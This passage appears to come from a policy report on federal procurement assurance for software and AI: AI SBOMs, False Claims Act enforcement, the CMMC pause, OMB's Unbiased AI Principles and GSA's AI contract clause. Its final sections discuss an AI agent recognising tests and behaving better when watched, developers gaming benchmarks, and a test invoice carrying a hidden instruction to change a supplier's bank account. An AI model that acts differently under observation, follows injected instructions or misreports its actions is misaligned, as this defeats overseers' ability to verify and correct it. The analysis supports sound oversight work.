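The hash is also of limited use when the model runs on the developer's servers, as most chatbots do. The agency cannot calculate the hash, so it has to trust that the developer's figure is correct and that the hashed model is the one answering its requests. The G7 list also does not specifically call for the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a user types anything. Changing these instructions can change the model's behavior considerably without changing the weights or their hash.

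The G7 list does cover behavior, but mostly in the developer's own words. The model description should include capabilities and known limitations, and the performance section can include security test results, such as how well the model resists manipulation. Developers can also link to a model card, which describes the model's purpose and test performance. A customer cannot check a statement about limitations by comparing it with the delivered software, as they could with a list of libraries. These parts of the AI SBOM are therefore closer to an attestation, and they will omit any problem the developer has not discovered.

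Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work from 2021 to 2025, liked much of the G7 proposal but told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that many of the proposal's groups are "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organizations. Two developers could reasonably describe the same model's limitations in very different terms, whereas a version number means much the same thing to every vendor.

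The working group also considered adding an element for how much a system can decide or do on its own. Members agreed that this matters for security because it would help an agency judge how much damage a compromised system could do. They decided not to make it a separate element, noting that countries may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

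## Penalties for false statements and the Pentagon's outside assessors

The main deterrent to signing a false security statement is the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Defense Department relied on this threat for years while its contractors graded their own cybersecurity. It then created a program for outside assessors to check those grades, but suspended most of the checks in July 2026, before they became a general requirement.

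### What the government has to prove

Suppose a machine shop makes valves for the Navy and keeps the Navy's drawings on its computers. Its contract requires multi-factor authentication and other listed safeguards. The shop tells the Navy it has them all, although it doesn't, and sends an invoice every month. To win a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the government has to prove falsity, knowledge and materiality.

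It is easy to prove a statement false if the shop claimed to use multi-factor authentication and its staff log in with only a password, but much harder if the shop promised only to "manage risks appropriately".

Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An owner who signs without asking anyone can therefore be liable even without meaning to deceive the Navy, but one who checked carefully and got it wrong is not liable.

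Materiality is the least settled element for cybersecurity. National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, under which the broken term must be so central to the contract that the government would not have paid had it known. The Navy might well have paid for good valves anyway. Continuing to pay after learning of a violation also counts heavily against the government under *Escobar*, so an agency that routinely overlooks a security requirement weakens any later lawsuit. A contract can declare a term material to payment, as OMB has done for AI, but a court does not have to accept that label.

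The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. These whistleblowers typically receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026).

### A calculation for the machine shop

Suppose the Navy pays the shop $6 million on 36 monthly invoices, the shop saved $300,000 by leaving out safeguards, and the penalty is $20,000 per invoice. The shop's liability depends mostly on how a court measures the Navy's loss. The shop would argue that the Navy got usable valves and lost at most the $300,000 in missing safeguards. The government could argue that it would have paid nothing had it known, so it lost the whole $6 million.

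| Outcome | Loss | Multiplier | Penalties | Total | Chance of being caught at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement over the missing security | $300,000 | 2 | None | $600,000 | 50% |
| Judgment over the missing security | $300,000 | 3 | $720,000 | $1.62 million | 19% |
| Judgment over the whole contract | $6 million | 3 | $720,000 | $18.72 million | 1.6% |

The last column is the $300,000 saving divided by the total. It leaves out legal fees and lost business, which would make cheating less attractive. A whistleblower who received 18 percent would get $108,000 from the settlement and almost $3.4 million from the largest judgment.

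### Settlements from 2019 to 2026

The Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to bring such cases. The department no longer uses the name but still pursues the cases. The table shows two of the settlements that came before 2026, one from 2019 that predates the initiative, and two from 2026.

| Company | Settlement | Subject of the alleged misstatement | Who raised it | Breach |
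|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $8.6 million, 2019 | Security of video surveillance software | An employee of a reseller | None shown |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million, 2022 | Compliance with security terms in federal contracts | A former employee | The claim concerned compliance, not a breach |
| Illumina | $9.8 million, 2025 | Security of software in gene-sequencing machines | A former executive | None |
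| LOGZONE | $507,144, June 2026 | Its cybersecurity score | Government assessors | None reported |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million, November 2026 | Compliance with security terms in defense and NASA contracts | A former director of security | None alleged |

Most settlements under the initiative concern how contractors protect government information on their own computers. Cisco's and Illumina's are more relevant to buying secure software because they concerned flaws in the products themselves. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm And Government Contractors* (2025), the government alleged that Illumina sold machines with vulnerable software from 2016 to 2023, failed to correct known flaws and falsely told agencies that the software met security standards. The settlement did not establish liability. GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses*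 puts the whistleblower's share at $1.9 million.

The ILC settlement is the largest so far. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) reports that outside consultants had told ILC that dozens of required safeguards were missing. The companies had also stored defense information with a cloud provider without making sure the provider met the equivalent of FedRAMP's moderate baseline. The former director of security said he had raised concerns internally before he sued, and he will receive $2.35 million. Half of the $13 million is restitution, so the government settled for twice its claimed loss. ILC did not admit liability.

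Ten days later, the Justice Department announced a $5 million settlement with Johnson Controls over poor documentation and weak control of access to protected information. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) attributes the case to separate lawsuits by two whistleblowers.

### Contractors grading themselves

Since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Technical drawings of military parts are a typical example. Contractors that hold CUI must meet 110 requirements from NIST Special Publication 800-171, unless they sell only off-the-shelf products.

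Contractors have to assess themselves and report a score. A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. Each gap lowers the score, some by more than one point, so the lowest possible score is −203.

Contractors had good reason to report high scores, and some of the scores were far too high. LOGZONE, a logistics company that worked for the Navy, gave itself a perfect 110. Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024. ILC's two companies would have scored −59 and 21, but ILC had not written the security plans that a score requires, and it reported neither result.

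These companies were caught, so their cases are weak evidence of how common overstatement was. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a broader 2019 finding by the department's inspector general that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for CUI. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys in which contractors' confidence exceeded their proof of compliance, conducted by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products and services. No known public study compares self-reported scores with independent assessments for a random sample of contractors.

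### Three levels of assessment

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors met requirements that mostly already applied to them. Contractors complained about the complexity and cost of the first version, so the department simplified it in 2021 and finalized the new version in October 2024.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
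|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information about a federal contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor, every three years; an accredited outside firm if the CUI is defense-related |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programs or high-value assets | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. Even a contractor with an outside certificate can therefore be liable under the False Claims Act if its affirmation is false.

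The department began a three-year phase-in on November 10, 2025. Phase I relied on self-assessments. Phase II, due a year later, would have required contractors with defense-related CUI to hold a certificate from an outside assessor before they could win a contract.

The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Contractors' estimates are higher, partly because they include the cost of meeting the requirements. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessment and any necessary fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The Small Business Administration has cited costs of nearly $600,000 for individual companies.

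These figures overstate what CMMC itself costs. A company that already held CUI should have paid for the 110 safeguards years ago, so its only new costs are the assessment and the preparation for it. If it still faces large bills for fixes, it probably wasn't meeting the terms of its existing contracts. Companies entering the defense market face the full cost, but they would face most of it even without CMMC.

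The program also seemed unlikely to have enough assessors. By December 2025 it had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If each firm completed one assessment a week, they could certify about 14,000 companies in the three years before the first certificates expired. The firms would fall short if even a tenth of the department's roughly 200,000 contractors needed a certificate.

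GAO found that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials intended to waive the assessments where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

### The suspension of Phase II

On July 13, 2026, four months after GAO's warning, the department suspended Phase II for everyone. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the paperwork was driving small businesses away, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. (The Defense Department is now also called the Department of War.) National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that the department put all pending and future milestones "in abeyance until further notice". Contracting officers had to remove requirements for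 outside certificates from solicitations and, over time, from existing contracts.

The 110 requirements remain in force, as do self-assessments and annual affirmations, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). The department can still send its own assessors to selected contractors.

A task force then asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because the respondents were the companies that would have had to pay. Davies also wanted the program to depend less on assessments that capture a single point in time. Common Criteria certificates have the same weakness.

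In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. One likely reform is clearer marking of CUI. Small contractors told the House subcommittee on November 18 that vague markings force them to secure whole sets of documents when only a small part is sensitive. Lattie said the task force had also concluded that better marking was the most promising way to reduce how many companies bear these costs. This would save money without lowering the standard for information that needs protection. Phase II was still on hold at the time of the hearing.

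No known public source gives the number of certificates issued. In a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin benefits if contractors keep pursuing certification, and companies interested in it were probably more likely to answer. Some contractors may want the certificate to satisfy larger customers or reduce their legal risk. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the task force that there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside checks, but it also has an obvious interest in them.

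### Does the threat of a lawsuit keep statements honest?

With Phase II suspended, the Defense Department again relies mainly on self-assessment backed by liability. One advantage is that the government can pursue a company for a false statement even if the company has not been breached. Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, has said that enforcement targets misrepresentation rather than the victims of breaches, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's civil cyber-fraud initiative lives on* (2026). Another advantage is that the whistleblower's share of a settlement gives people who know the truth a strong reason to report it. A former director of engineering at Raytheon received $1,512,000 from an $8.4 million settlement, according to Alston Privacy (2025).

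Some companies report their own violations. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million after disclosing that they had left out required safeguards and given protected files to a software company in Egypt whose staff were not authorized to see them. EnforceMintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under The False Claims Act In 2025* notes that companies that disclose violations and cooperate can get a lower damages multiplier.

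But settlements are rare. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, nine cybersecurity settlements brought in $52 million, less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act. Arnold & Porter counted 17 settlements between the start of the initiative and early November 2026, ten of which involved the Defense Department's rules for CUI. If 50,000 contractors held CUI and a tenth of them overstated their compliance (both figures are assumptions), ten settlements would mean that about 0.2 percent of the offenders had paid. That is far below the 1.6 percent the machine shop would have to face before cheating became unprofitable, even with a court trebling the value of the whole contract.

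The true risk is higher than 0.2 percent, because whistleblower suits start under seal and some are presumably still pending. Recoveries in cybersecurity cases also more than tripled in each of the past two years, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*. Executives may fear a fraud case more than its likely cost justifies. Still, liability alone would not make cheating unprofitable for a company like the machine shop unless the chance of detection rose many times over.

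Enforcement also depends heavily on insiders, who started 11 of the 17 cases. Several held senior positions in security or engineering, where they could see both what the company had promised and what it did. In a five-person company, the owner may be the only person who can see both. Government assessors can fill this gap, as they did with LOGZONE, but only where they carry out assessments.

Successful cases tend to involve plain facts, such as an inflated score, a missing security plan or a consultant's warning that management ignored. A company that adopts all the required safeguards but runs them badly is much harder to sue successfully. The hedged promises in the secure software attestation would have been even harder to enforce.

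The government could make the threat more credible by assessing a random sample of contractors. In the machine shop example, a chance of being caught of at least 19 percent would make cheating unprofitable if the government wins a judgment for the missing security. With 50,000 contractors, that would take about 3,100 assessments a year over a three-year contract, compared with about 16,700 a year to certify all of them. However, the government would have to take offenders to court, because with a $600,000 settlement the shop would still profit from cheating unless the chance of being caught reached 50 percent.

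## Federal contract terms for AI since 2025

Federal agencies mainly ask AI vendors for documents and promises to make an effort, so they rely on vendors' honesty as much as the Pentagon does when contractors assess their own compliance. None of the known terms requires alignment in general, but several cover narrower matters, such as accuracy or a record of what the model did.

### The two Unbiased AI Principles

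OMB issued two memoranda on AI on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires impact assessments. M-25-22, which covers how they buy it, discourages contracts that make it hard to change vendors and asks agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply them.

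The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

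A developer can more easily vouch for its own neutrality than for its model's truthfulness. It knows which judgments it deliberately put into the model, but every current model sometimes gets facts wrong, so none can fully meet the truth-seeking principle as written. Neutrality is harder for the agency to check. Suppose an employee asks what a carbon tax is, and the model explains it and adds that only a fool would oppose one. The answer is not neutral, but the developer has broken its part of the rule only if it deliberately put that opinion there, and the model might have picked it up from its training text.

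M-26-04 took effect on December 11, 2025. Since then, every new solicitation for an LLM has had to include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to an existing contract before using an option to extend it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. No known public source shows how many met the deadline.

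The memorandum does not bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source license, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies decide whether to apply it to models they build and to other kinds of AI, such as image generators. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

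### What vendors have to hand over

Suppose a labor agency wants a chatbot to answer employers' questions about overtime pay. It must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model card, or a similar summary of the whole system or its data
- guides or tutorials for users
- a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary email inbox will do

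A large developer probably has all of these already, so the minimum costs it very little.

Because the public will use this chatbot, the agency may also request the standing instructions on how the model should handle disputed questions, the kinds of output its filters block, any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts. For example, a tester asks the chatbot to argue for extending overtime pay to more workers, then against it, and compares how readily and how well it argues each side.

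The vendor supplies these documents, and OMB does not require an outside assessor or set a passing score. OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency that buys through a reseller may learn even less, since the reseller knows only what the developer tells it. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that barely tests, much as a software product with many reported vulnerabilities can look worse than one nobody has examined.

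Agencies should label the requirements as material to payment. This label supports ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it could also help the government in a False Claims Act case. An agency could not end the contract for default over a single wrong answer from the overtime chatbot, because the vendor must first refuse to fix the problem.

M-26-04 uses the word "alignment" in a note directing agencies to check the alignment of open-source models with the two principles. In that note, the word means only that a model's answers conform to the principles. A model could answer every question accurately and neutrally and still misuse its access to an agency's payroll system.

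### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause on March 6, 2026, for a planned update of the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that many agencies buy from. It gave vendors two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to April 3. After heavy criticism, it published a second draft on June 17 and held a listening session on July 14. GSA said the issue was complex enough that it wanted more feedback before choosing between a class deviation and formal rulemaking (GSA, 2026).

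GSA first issued its AI contract clause as a class deviation. It released the final text on September 28, which let contracting officers use the clause immediately, and the clause took effect on October 19. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives November 6 as the planned date for adding the clause to the Schedule, with formal rulemaking to follow.

The clause kept the number 552.239-7001 throughout, but its content changed a great deal. The table compares the text of the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with descriptions of the later versions, mainly from Mondaq (2026), Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

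| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final clause, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM will process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Refusals | Barred if based on the vendor's own policies; license for any lawful government purpose | Narrower license | No ban reported |
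| Neutrality and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Detailed duties, including a ban on adding bias through training data or instructions | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Testing and suspension | Government may test at any time and suspend use until the vendor fixes problems | Suspension until the vendor fixes problems | Government may test, and may suspend use at any time |
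| Supply chain | American AI only | Screening for foreign control; duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data; preference for American systems |
| Notices | 7 days for weaker safeguards; 72 hours for security incidents | 72 hours for any incident at a company handling government data | 7 days for weaker safeguards; 30 days before replacing a model; 72 hours for incidents that may affect government data |
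| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, with notice and a chance to fix the problem first | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

The narrower scope makes the biggest practical difference. The March draft required a consulting firm to disclose a chatbot that its staff used to tidy their notes. The final clause normally does not cover the firm if the government neither receives nor uses the chatbot.

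The March version of the rule on American AI would have been nearly impossible to follow because it prohibited any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, that covers an open-source library maintained by a volunteer in Finland. The final clause instead requires vendors to maximize the use of systems developed and run in the United States, and to disclose whether anyone modified a model to satisfy a foreign government.

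Open models caused a different problem. A developer may publish its model's weights for anyone to download, and an integrator may then use them to build a records search tool and sell it to an agency. The developer has no contract with the integrator and no reason to sign one. The June draft nevertheless extended duties along the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this included companies that might have no part in the main contract. The PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called such duties unworkable. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that rule.

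It excused integrators from passing on the requirements about foreign control for "fully open" models, whose weights, code and training data are all public, but not for models with only public weights. The distinction makes some sense, because an outsider can search published training data for signs of tampering but can learn much less from weights alone.

### The March draft's ban on refusals

The Orange Book and its successors called for more protection than vendors would otherwise have provided, but in one respect the March draft of GSA's clause called for less. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model provider. The draft also gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting vendor terms.

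An analyst at a civilian agency might ask a model for working code to exploit a flaw in a router, to test the agency's own network. The request is lawful, but the model might refuse it because its training taught it to decline such requests, a standing instruction forbids them, or a separate filter blocks the answer.

The draft expressly did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights. The vendor would therefore have had to remove the instruction and switch off the filter, but could have kept a refusal learned in training. This distinction is odd, since that refusal also follows from the vendor's policy. It would have favored vendors that build their limits into the weights over those that use filters, although a filter is easier to inspect and to adjust for one customer.

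The ban had a reasonable purpose. Filters designed for the general public can flag lawful agency work, such as studying malware or preparing for a disease outbreak. An agency that depends on a model also has good reason to worry that the vendor could suddenly change its policy. Unlike a vendor's policy team, officials answer to courts and Congress for how they use AI.

But the ban would have removed protection against people with unlawful purposes. An intruder who stole the analyst's password could have asked for the same code, with no filter to block the request. The ban also covered every discretionary policy, including limits a vendor had set because its model performs badly at a task. A narrower term could have let an agency ask the vendor to relax particular filters for named staff, with a log of what they did.

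The draft conflicted with other federal requirements and with itself. OMB had told agencies to collect each vendor's acceptable use policy, but the clause would have partly overridden those policies. The draft required vendors to report any change that materially "decreases safety guardrails", but it also prohibited one of the main things guardrails do.

Crowell & Moring report that the June draft pulled back from the broad license, and published accounts of the final clause do not mention a ban on refusals. The final clause still overrides any conflicting commercial terms, which could include a vendor's usage limits.

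### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The March draft came out during a dispute about the same issue. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that the Defense Department had reportedly given Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an ultimatum to allow their use for "all lawful purposes". The company refused, and the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work.

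Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. He also said that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with personal data the government can already buy legally. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but it objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

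Both arguments have some force. The Pentagon already accepts technical limits from its suppliers, such as the maximum speed of an aircraft, and Amodei's point about reliability resembles a limit of that kind. The restriction on surveillance, by contrast, concerns what the government ought to do even if the model works perfectly. Democratic countries normally leave that decision to legislators, and Amodei in effect replied that legislators had not yet made it.

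Womack's newsletter article *What Anthropic Refused* (2026) treats the GSA clause and the Pentagon's ultimatum as parts of the same fight. The timing and similar wording support this view, but no known document shows that the Pentagon dispute led to the draft clause, and other parts of the clause clearly came from the 2025 executive order.

By late October 2026 the government's position on Anthropic had become inconsistent. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the supply chain designation. Such requests usually follow a loss before a smaller panel of judges, so the designation was presumably still at least partly in force. Meanwhile, civilian agencies were buying more from the company. On October 27, GSA announced a 40 percent discount on Claude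 for all three branches of government, and the Department of Health and Human Services had just said it intended to award a Claude contract without competition.

This case does not clearly show how much power the government has over AI developers' policies. Anthropic was willing to lose federal business to keep two restrictions, and civilian agencies still wanted its product. A smaller company that depended on federal sales might have dropped the restrictions.

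Prices also suggest that vendors want more from these contracts than immediate revenue. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) notes that the previous agreement had offered Claude for $1. OpenAI gives agencies half off, and Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency until mid-November. Developers presumably accept such prices to win users and establish themselves before agencies settle on a supplier. Under the lemons argument, a careful vendor needs buyers who pay extra for careful work, and an agency that pays almost nothing is not doing so. The agency could still reward care by choosing which developers get access to its staff and data.

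### The clause as it took effect

Several summaries of the final clause differ from its wording. Mondaq describes the new standard as a single obligation to use reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The sentence that FedScoop quotes requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions, prioritizing accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, but it also adds "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

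The clause's poor grammar makes it hard to interpret. Read literally, it requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty, which makes little sense when the model is answering the questions. If the duty is meant to apply to the model, it is unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough or whether every overconfident answer breaches the contract. A court would probably choose the more lenient reading, since no vendor could comply with the stricter one.

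Accounts also differ on subcontractors. FedScoop says contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet them rather than just "due diligence", which suggests that the first standard replaces the second. Wiley and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe a duty to use best efforts to conduct due diligence. On that reading, a contractor must try hard to investigate its suppliers but is not automatically in breach if a supplier misleads it.

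The clause no longer contains most of the neutrality principle, although the executive order and M-26-04 still bind agencies. Vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles if an agency asks, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". An agency that wants to comply fully with M-26-04 may have to add its own terms to an order.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "ideological content" could mean whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology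 thought an official could still use the remaining language to pressure a vendor, but less easily than before.

Businesses were less enthusiastic about the drafts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had serious objections in the summer, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). None of the three gave FedScoop its view of the final version. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said the clause had improved but parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market. No known study estimates what compliance costs.

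The clause's financial penalty is small. If an agency ends a $400,000 order because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor owes at most $100,000 towards the cost of removing the system. Under the same formula, Perplexity, which charges an agency $0.25, would owe at most about six cents. The right to suspend use "at any time" is a much stronger sanction, because the government no longer has to cite a performance problem. Suspension also disrupts the work of agency staff who rely on the model.

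None of these terms is itself a statute. A new administration could revoke the executive order and M-26-04, as Vought did with the software attestation. GSA's clause stays in force until the agency rescinds it or writes it into its regulation. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the vocabulary is changing too, since an executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" a day after GSA issued the clause.

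### Terms that touch on alignment

Most of the final clause concerns the government's data, including who owns it, where vendors may store it, and how they must delete it when a contract ends. Vendors may not train models on it without permission. These terms protect an agency from a careless or greedy vendor, but they don't address unexpected behavior by the model itself.

Four terms are more relevant to alignment because they concern how the model behaves. Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to check invoices and approve payments under $10,000.

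The accuracy term covers what the agent tells the staff. If someone asks why it approved an invoice, the vendor must have made reasonable efforts to ensure that the agent answers factually. This matters for alignment because a model that misleads its users is hard to supervise. But the term applies to answers, and an agent could approve the wrong invoices without being asked about them.

The clause partly addresses that gap by requiring the vendor to provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". An audit trail would show, for example, that the agent opened the invoice, looked up the supplier and approved the payment. According to MeriTalk, the clause requires only a summary of the steps the system records, and specifically does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That limit is sensible, since no vendor can yet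 reliably explain that reasoning. However, because only recorded steps are covered, a vendor whose system records few of them has little to disclose. The March draft listed more, including direct links to sources and the reasons for sending a request to one model instead of another.

The government can also test the model, including for safety. The March draft let agencies run their own benchmarks on the system as configured for government users, and keep those benchmarks secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass, but also harder to challenge an unfair result. A tester could, for example, give the payment agent an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account and see whether the agent follows it. Published accounts of the clause mention no definition of safety, no passing score and no duty to test. Few agencies probably have staff who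 could design such tests, and no known source reports that an agency has used this right.

A vendor must give 30 days' written notice before replacing the agent's model. It must report within seven calendar days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its outputs less truthful. The agent could process a week of payments before the agency hears about such a change, and the vendor is the first to judge whether the effect is large enough to report. A contractor that rents the model from another company must first learn of the change itself, and Legal 500 advises such contractors to write reporting duties into their supplier agreements.

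No known contract term covers whether the agent would behave the same way with a higher spending limit or without an audit trail. The neutrality rules would not help either, since OMB says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for technical tools, such as one that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. M-26-04 is only a recommendation for national security systems, where an AI agent could do some of the greatest damage.

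## What an alignment requirement in a contract could ask for

Suppose the agency that uses an AI agent to approve invoices wants to close this gap in its next contract. The agency wants evidence that the agent will not approve false invoices, get around its $10,000 limit or misreport what it did, even when nobody checks. No known source gives the cost of such evidence for an AI model, so the table uses the nearest earlier program as a rough guide.

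| Evidence | Who could check it | Cost of the nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement of development practices | The developer's employees, and investigators after something goes wrong | $800 to $1,200 per vendor for the software attestation, by official estimates |
| Test results | Anyone able to repeat the tests on the same model | None known |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator, as far as its access reaches | $300,000 to $750,000 at EAL4; about $367,000 for one FedRAMP assessment |
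| Safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Specialists who can see the developer's evidence | About $4 million for LOCK's extra assurance work |
| Notice of incidents and model changes | The developer's employees, and outsiders who happen to notice | None known; mostly monitoring and staff time |

### Signed statements

The agency gains little by having the developer sign a statement that its model is aligned, because a developer that signed in good faith and was wrong would not be liable under the False Claims Act. A statement about practices is easier to enforce, because the developer's employees know whether it is true. The developer could declare that it tested the model for deception, that it did not train the model on those tests, and that a named team had the power to stop the release.

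A careless developer might still truthfully sign an attestation after running a handful of easy tests, and its safety team might never have stopped anything. The agency would learn more from the team's record, such as which releases it delayed and the test results at the time. Developers would probably resist sharing this record, since it could also reveal problems in products already on sale.

### Tests that a model may recognize

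Suppose a tester gives the agent 1,000 simulated invoices, each with an opportunity to break a rule, and it breaks none. An agent that broke rules 0.3 percent of the time would pass this test about one time in twenty, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3 percent. If the agent meets 200,000 such opportunities a year, a rate below 0.3 percent could still mean up to 600 violations.

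This calculation assumes that the agent treats the test like real work. Developers have reported that some models write, in their reasoning before answering, that they are probably being tested. Suppose the agent recognizes 800 of the 1,000 invoices as a test and follows the rules on those. Only the other 200 are evidence of its normal behavior, and the upper limit rises to 1.5 percent, or 3,000 violations a year. If it recognizes all 1,000, the result sets no limit. The agency doesn't know how many the agent recognized, so it can't tell which figure applies.

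Tests are better for rejecting a model than for clearing it, since a model may pass only because it recognized the test. An agent that follows a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank account has a problem whether or not it recognized the test.

The agency could make its test harder to recognize by altering a few old invoices and mixing them with the day's real ones. The agency would need staff to prepare the altered invoices and stop any bad payment. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could see the altered invoices afterwards, although GSA's clause forbids training on government data without permission.

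Developers can improve their results by simpler means, such as training a model on published tests, reporting only the best of several runs, or testing a version with stricter filters than the one they sell.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

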